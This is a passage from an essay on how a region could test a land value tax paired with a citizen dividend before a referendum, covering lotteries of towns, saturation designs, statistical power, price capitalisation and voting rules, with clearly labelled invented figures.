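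In this invented region, the land is worth €100 billion and a 2 per cent tax raises €2 billion a year. Half of that replaces the property tax. The other half, together with €800 million saved on benefits, pays each resident €1,800 a year. The table shows the effect on four households if rents stay the same and landlords pay the tax on rented homes.

| Household | Dividend | Property tax saved | Land tax | Benefits lost | Yearly change |
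|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Renting couple, two children, no benefits | €7,200 | – | – | – | +€7,200 |
| Couple who own land worth €200,000 | €3,600 | €2,500 | €4,000 | – | +€2,100 |
| Widow who owns land worth €400,000 | €1,800 | €3,000 | €8,000 | – | −€3,200 |
| Single renter on benefits | €1,800 | – | – | €4,800 | −€3,000 |

If landlords and businesses are included, the region's gains and losses cancel out until people change their behaviour. The losers include the single renter, who is probably among the region's poorest people.

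A real land tax could be on a similar scale. Using a deliberately simple model, Tax Policy Associates (2026) estimates that a 1.28 per cent tax on residential land could replace England's council tax and residential stamp duty, though without paying a dividend.

### A survey that states the tax

The region could start with a survey of all kinds of residents, including those who would lose money. *NY Renters and Homeowners Want Property Tax Reforms Now* (Thompson, 2026) reports that a majority of New Yorkers want a land value tax. That measures prior support, and people may answer differently once they know what they would pay.

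*Key predictors for climate policy support and political mobilization* (2023) describes a suitable method, which Swiss researchers used a week before the country's 2021 vote on a climate law. They showed each person pairs of proposals with different taxes on housing, road transport, flights and food, and different uses for the revenue, then asked them to rate each proposal. The taxes were varied at random, so the researchers could estimate how a higher one changed support.

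The region could vary the land tax and the dividend in the same way, and tell people roughly what each version would mean for their own household. This avoids measuring support for a dividend that nobody seems to pay for. It may also reveal that more households would lose than gain, a problem that better information cannot solve. Duke and Gao (2017), in *Public Acceptability and Land Value Taxation*, based an experiment on a model in which a land tax does the most good overall but a vote would defeat it for this reason.

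If the AI wrote hundreds of versions, the region should survey new people about the winning one, because its first score was probably partly luck. Even if the result is poor, people might still endorse the redesign after trying it. Only about a third of people in the Stockholm area who had an opinion favoured the congestion charge just before they tried it.

### Towns chosen by lot

Next, the region draws 40 of its 120 towns in a public lottery, with separate draws for rich and poor towns so that the sample has the same share of each as the region. The lottery prevents officials from favoring towns where the plan is likely to do well, as Chinese ministries often did when choosing pilot sites.

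The law must make the tax compulsory in the places that test it. If people could opt out, those most likely to vote against the plan, such as the widow, would leave the trial. Compensating her would keep her in the trial, but she would then be judging a different policy.

Each town should use the region's tax rate and dividend, and the regional budget should cover any shortfall and take any surplus. If towns kept their own revenue, those with expensive land could pay large dividends and those with cheap land almost none.

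The ordinary tax and benefits offices should run the trial with their usual staff, because a specially recruited team might win support for a service that the region could not provide to a million people. In Kenya, the benefit of extra teachers seemed to depend on who managed them.

An independent body should ask everyone affected whether the region ought to adopt the plan, and separately how it has affected them. That includes landlords who live elsewhere and people in neighbouring towns, who might face higher rents if renters moved there. The Moving to Opportunity evaluation did not include the neighbours.

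### Covering different shares of residents

If every town in the trial adopted the whole plan, the region could not separate the effect of receiving the dividend from the effect of living among people who receive it. *Optimal design of experiments in the presence of interference* (Baird, Bohren and colleagues, 2018) analyses a design that can separate them, which was used in the French job-counselling experiment. The design randomly sets the share of each town's residents to cover, then randomly selects which residents to include.

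The region could draw lots by address. At a chosen address, the owner pays the land tax in place of the property tax, and the people living there get the dividend in place of benefits. Only people who lived there before the draw qualify, or others would move in to collect the money. Here are some invented results:

| Share covered | Support among covered residents | Support among others | Support in the whole town |
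|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | – | 40% | 40% |
| 15% | 52% | 38% | 40% |
| 85% | 47% | 30% | 44% |

In the towns with 85 per cent coverage, covered residents are 17 points more favourable than their neighbours. But part of that gap exists because the neighbours have turned against the plan, perhaps because they resent missing out. Baird and colleagues recommend judging a policy by its effect on everyone:

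effect on the town = p × change among covered people + (1 − p) × change among others

Here p is the share covered, and both changes are measured against towns where nobody is covered. With 85 per cent coverage, the effect is 0.85 × 7 + 0.15 × (−10), or about 4 points.

A pilot can also understate a policy's benefits. Baird and colleagues give the example of treating people for intestinal worms. Where worms are common, treated people soon catch them again, so they end up little healthier than their untreated neighbours, although treating nearly everyone would work. Similarly, if the land tax led owners to build on empty plots, rents might fall for covered and uncovered residents alike, and comparing the two groups within one town would miss that benefit.

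Researchers can test whether the effect changes with coverage by covering different shares of people in different areas. If they use two shares, the best are about 15 and 85 per cent when neighbours' answers are unrelated, and further apart when neighbours tend to agree. They need at least three shares to see whether support changes steadily or suddenly.

Spreading towns across several shares leaves fewer towns for each comparison. Cai, Pouget-Abadie and Airoldi (2022), in *Optimizing Randomized and Deterministic Saturation Designs under Interference*, show that simpler designs are better if people do not affect one another. For a plan that could change rents throughout a town, the extra complexity is probably worthwhile.

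### What 40 towns can detect

Suppose the region compares 20 towns that have the plan with 20 that do not, and surveys 100 people in each. That makes 4,000 answers, but people in the same town share land prices, employers and local news, so their answers partly repeat one another. Statisticians measure this with the within-town correlation, ρ. It is 0 if answers from the same town are no more alike than answers from different towns, and 1 if everyone in a town gives the same answer.

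With m people surveyed per town, the number of answers shrinks in effect to:

effective answers = total answers ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

If ρ is 0.02, this gives 4,000 ÷ 2.98, or about 1,340. J-PAL's *Power calculations* sets out how to turn this into the smallest difference that a trial can reliably detect. When half the towns have the plan and support is near 50 per cent, the formula reduces to:

smallest detectable difference = 2.8 ÷ √(effective answers)

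The 2.8 comes from the conventions of accepting a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and requiring an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. The result is 0.076, or 7.6 percentage points. The trial would detect a true difference of about 5.3 points only half the time, and would usually miss anything smaller.

| Towns | People surveyed in each | ρ | Effective answers | Smallest detectable difference (points) |
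|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 40 | 100 | 0.02 | 1,340 | 7.6 |
| 40 | 1,000 | 0.02 | 1,910 | 6.4 |
| 80 | 50 | 0.02 | 2,020 | 6.2 |
| 80 | 100 | 0.02 | 2,680 | 5.4 |
| 40 | 100 | 0.05 | 670 | 10.8 |

Surveying half as many people in each of 80 towns helps more than surveying ten times as many people in the original 40.

A ρ of 0.02 means support typically varies between towns by about 7 points either side of the average. This value may be too low for a land tax, because land prices differ so much from place to place. Jakiela's *Clustering* lists correlations from real studies that range from 0.01 for the assets of small businesses in Indian neighbourhoods to 0.62 for maths scores in Kenyan classrooms, though none concerns political opinions.

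A trial with only ten towns at 85 per cent coverage and ten with none would detect the invented 4-point effect about one time in five. Surveying the same people before and after the trial would help, because many of the differences between towns existed before it began.

A trial of this size could detect an effect as large as the 19-point rise in support between Stockholm's 2005 and 2006 surveys, but it could not predict the winner of a close referendum.

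### Towns with a twenty-year promise

The plan lasts three years in most of the towns, but the region could promise a few towns twenty years. People there would have more reason to retrain, build or move, just as recipients of long-term payments in Kenya had more reason to save.

A long commitment matters especially for a land tax, because buyers may pay less for land that comes with a higher tax bill. Suppose the plan adds €1,000 a year to the tax on a plot, and buyers subtract the full future cost from their offers, discounted at 5 per cent a year. The price falls by about €2,700 if the tax lasts three years, €12,500 if it lasts twenty, and €20,000 if it is permanent. Owners in a three-year trial would therefore face only about a seventh of the loss they would face under a permanent tax.

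Researchers disagree about whether prices fall like this. *Land Tax Changes and Full Capitalisation* (Høj, Jørgensen and Schou, 2018) found that Danish house prices fully reflected the cost of future land taxes after a reform in 2007. *The Incidence and Efficiency of Land Value Taxation* (Nielsson, Wroblewski and Yding, 2024) also studied Danish municipalities but found no effect on home prices, and its estimates were precise enough to rule out a full adjustment.

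Whether land prices fall enough to offset the tax affects who would oppose the plan. If they do, people who own land when the region announces the tax bear the whole loss, and later buyers get a discount that offsets their tax bills. Opposition might fade as homes changed hands, although even a buyer who got the discount would profit from abolishing the tax. If prices don't change, each new owner bears the cost in turn.

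The region can't wait twenty years for these results, so it would learn from the towns only how people behave in the early years of a long promise. If voters later rejected the plan, the region would also have to keep paying for it in those towns or break its promise, as the experimenters in Denver did.

### The whole region, then a vote

If the results from the towns are good enough, the region tries the plan everywhere for three years. This removes most of the remaining scale error, because builders, landlords and employers have to adjust to a policy that covers all their customers. It also gives every voter some experience of the plan. But no town is left without the plan for comparison, so researchers should ask the same questions in a similar region nearby.

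The region then restores the old system for six months before holding a binding referendum, so that status quo bias does not favour the plan. Stockholm also suspended its congestion charge before the vote, but a tax and benefit system is much harder to suspend. The region would have to keep its property tax records up to date, retain experienced benefits staff and give people on low incomes plenty of warning.

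Before the trial starts, the region should announce the referendum and the majority needed to win it, to reduce the risk of a protest vote like the one Gothenburg may have had. The AI that proposed the plan should not write the ballot question or the official information for voters.

Even a clear yes vote would not show what people will think in thirty years, when many voters will have grown up with the dividend. The region could promise a second vote after ten years, but people's values might have changed by then, and no trial can remove that uncertainty.

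### Would people accept being tested on?

Dur, Non and colleagues (2024), in *Who's Afraid of Policy Experiments?*, surveyed 2,114 people in the Netherlands about six uncertain policies. For each policy, respondents separately rated introducing it, not introducing it, and testing it on a random group. The table shows the share who approved of each option for three of the policies.

| Policy | Test it | Introduce it | Don't introduce it |
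|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Help unemployed people find vacancies | 64% | 45% | 14% |
| Spend more on catching corporate tax evasion | 54% | 63% | 10% |
| Relax job-search rules for welfare recipients | 47% | 19% | 51% |

A test was the most popular option for four of the six policies. People liked testing most when they had no strong view of the policy, and they rated a test below both alternatives in only 4 per cent of cases. If a party they favoured wanted many more experiments, 60 per cent would welcome it and 16 per cent would dislike it.

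Australians gave more mixed answers. Biddle, Gray and Hiscox's *Public support for Randomised Controlled Trials and nudge interventions* reports on an October 2022 survey of 3,468 people, 63 per cent of whom had never heard of a randomised controlled trial. After a short explanation, 83.4 per cent supported using controlled trials more in social policy, yet 60.4 per cent agreed that it is unfair to choose at random who gets a policy. Among people who had read the explanation, 38 per cent wanted to introduce a reform by trying it on those who needed it most, and 22 per cent by trying it on a random group.

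The land tax would probably seem less fair than anything in these surveys. Most of the policies offered people help or imposed extra checks on companies and suspected offenders, whereas the land tax trial could cost a randomly chosen widow €3,200 a year. Drawing lots between towns might cause less resentment than between next-door neighbours, but only drawing lots between neighbours shows how the two groups of neighbours affect each other. The region might reasonably give up some of that information to keep the public's consent.

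Independent evaluation should help, since 76 per cent of the Australians agreed that governments can't be trusted to evaluate their own policies.

### When the results disappoint

*Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments* (Briscese and List, 2024) describes a test of how people react to a real policy that failed. The Illinois treasurer's office emailed 7,500 people about college savings accounts and offered most of them $10, $50 or $100 to open one. Four people opened accounts, including one who had been offered nothing. A second round of 150,000 emails produced 21 accounts.

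In a follow-up survey of 143 officials who worked on such savings programmes, a randomly chosen half saw the results of the first round. Those officials became less interested in experiments generally, not just in this incentive. In a similar survey of 1,200 Americans, support for experiments did not fall after the bad news, but people trusted the agency's competence and integrity less. Explaining why unexpected results are useful restored some of that trust.

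An official who runs an honest test of the land tax therefore risks the agency's reputation, much as Campbell feared in 1969. The region could reduce this risk by announcing beforehand that the plan may fail and which results would lead the region to stop it.

Politicians may also misjudge what voters want. Among 126 Dutch politicians who answered a survey by Dur and colleagues, those who learned they had underestimated voters' support for experiments expressed more support themselves. But politicians who dislike academic research were probably less likely to respond.

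### Why a majority may refuse to try

*Learning While Voting* (Strulovici, 2010) gives one reason voters may reject even a worthwhile trial. In its model, people learn at different times whether a reform has helped them and can vote throughout, whereas in Fernandez and Rodrik's model they all learn at once. For example, a shopkeeper might learn in the first year of the land tax that new housing has brought customers, while a carpenter is still waiting to see whether the building boom will last.

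The carpenter has two reasons to be wary. If most people gain from the tax, they can make it permanent even if the carpenter loses, which Strulovici calls the loser trap. If the carpenter gains but most people do not, they can end the tax, which he calls winner frustration. Someone deciding alone would face neither risk, because they could keep whatever worked for them. A majority therefore values experimenting less than a single decision maker would, and in a very large electorate people vote as if there were nothing to gain from learning.

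Requiring unanimity to keep the reform would remove the loser trap but worsen winner frustration. Strulovici proposes raising the share of votes needed to continue as time passes. For example, the region could require 50 per cent after two years, 55 per cent after four and 60 per cent after six. If the reform is good, more people should have discovered by each later vote that they gain from it.

This result depends on how people learn. Strulovici also shows that if the news arrives as unexpected losses, a majority may continue a trial for too long. Freer, Martinelli and Wang (2020), in *Collective experimentation*, tested a simpler model in the laboratory. In theory, the best rule in their version was to hold no votes partway through, but groups in the laboratory did better under ordinary majority rule. The region could reasonably try a rising threshold, but it may not work as well in practice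 as in theory.

The Dutch survey does not contradict Strulovici, because people can like experiments in general and still vote against one that might cost them money.

### Changes that no town can try

The land tax is close to the limit of what a region can pilot. Biddle and colleagues find it difficult to imagine randomised trials of monetary policy, foreign policy, or major changes to income tax or social security. A region might manage a randomised trial of a land tax because owners cannot move their land to another town to avoid it.

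A new currency is harder to test. Money is useful because other people accept it, so a town that tried its own currency would mainly learn how inconvenient it is to trade with everyone else. A country could test the payment technology, but not how people would feel about giving up the old currency.

Constitutions are hard to test for a different reason, which is that a constitution determines who has the power to end its trial. If a country tried a new constitution for five years, the people who won office under it could use their new powers to keep it. Towns could try a new voting system for their own councils, but this would show little about how national parties would behave under it.

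Even a reversible policy can create a group that wants to keep it, as supporters of China's special economic zones hoped the zones would. After three years, some families will rely on the land tax dividend, and builders will have bought plots that are profitable only under the new rules. The region could avoid a dispute like the one over Próspera by promising investors nothing beyond the end date, but then fewer would build, and the trial would understate one of the plan's main benefits.

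### The cost of waiting

This programme would take at least seven years from the first survey to the referendum. An earlier version of the Dutch paper, by Dur, Non and colleagues (2023), includes a simple model of when a test is worth the delay. In the model, a policy might work or fail. The government can either adopt it for two periods, or test it on part of the population in the first period and adopt it in the second only if it works.

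Suppose the land tax would bring the region €100 million per period if it works and cost it the same amount if it fails, and a trial would cover a tenth of the population. The table shows the average result, in millions of euros, of adopting the tax at once and of testing it first.

| Chance that it works | Adopt at once | Test first |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 0 | 50 |
| 70% | 80 | 74 |
| 90% | 160 | 98 |

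Testing is better unless the region is already about 68 per cent sure that the plan will work. The model makes testing look better than it is, because it leaves out the cost of running the trial and assumes that the trial always gives the right answer.

The model also assumes that a region that adopts the plan at once must keep it for both periods. If the region could recognise a failure after the first period and repeal the plan, adopting at once would be worth €110 million when the chance of success is 70 per cent, compared with €74 million from testing first. So there is a good case for acting without a pilot when a policy is likely to work, easy to reverse and easy to judge once it covers everyone. There is also a good case in an emergency, when the harm from waiting may exceed what a trial could save.

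Those sums count only benefits and costs, and a region might reasonably want voters' consent as well. It could hold a referendum before adopting the plan and another a few years later, without a pilot in between.

The land tax would be fairly hard to judge without towns to compare, and abolishing it would disrupt many people's finances. A region that did not want to wait could still introduce the tax in stages, with a lottery to decide which towns go first. Every town would have the tax within four years, and until then the towns without it would serve as a control group.
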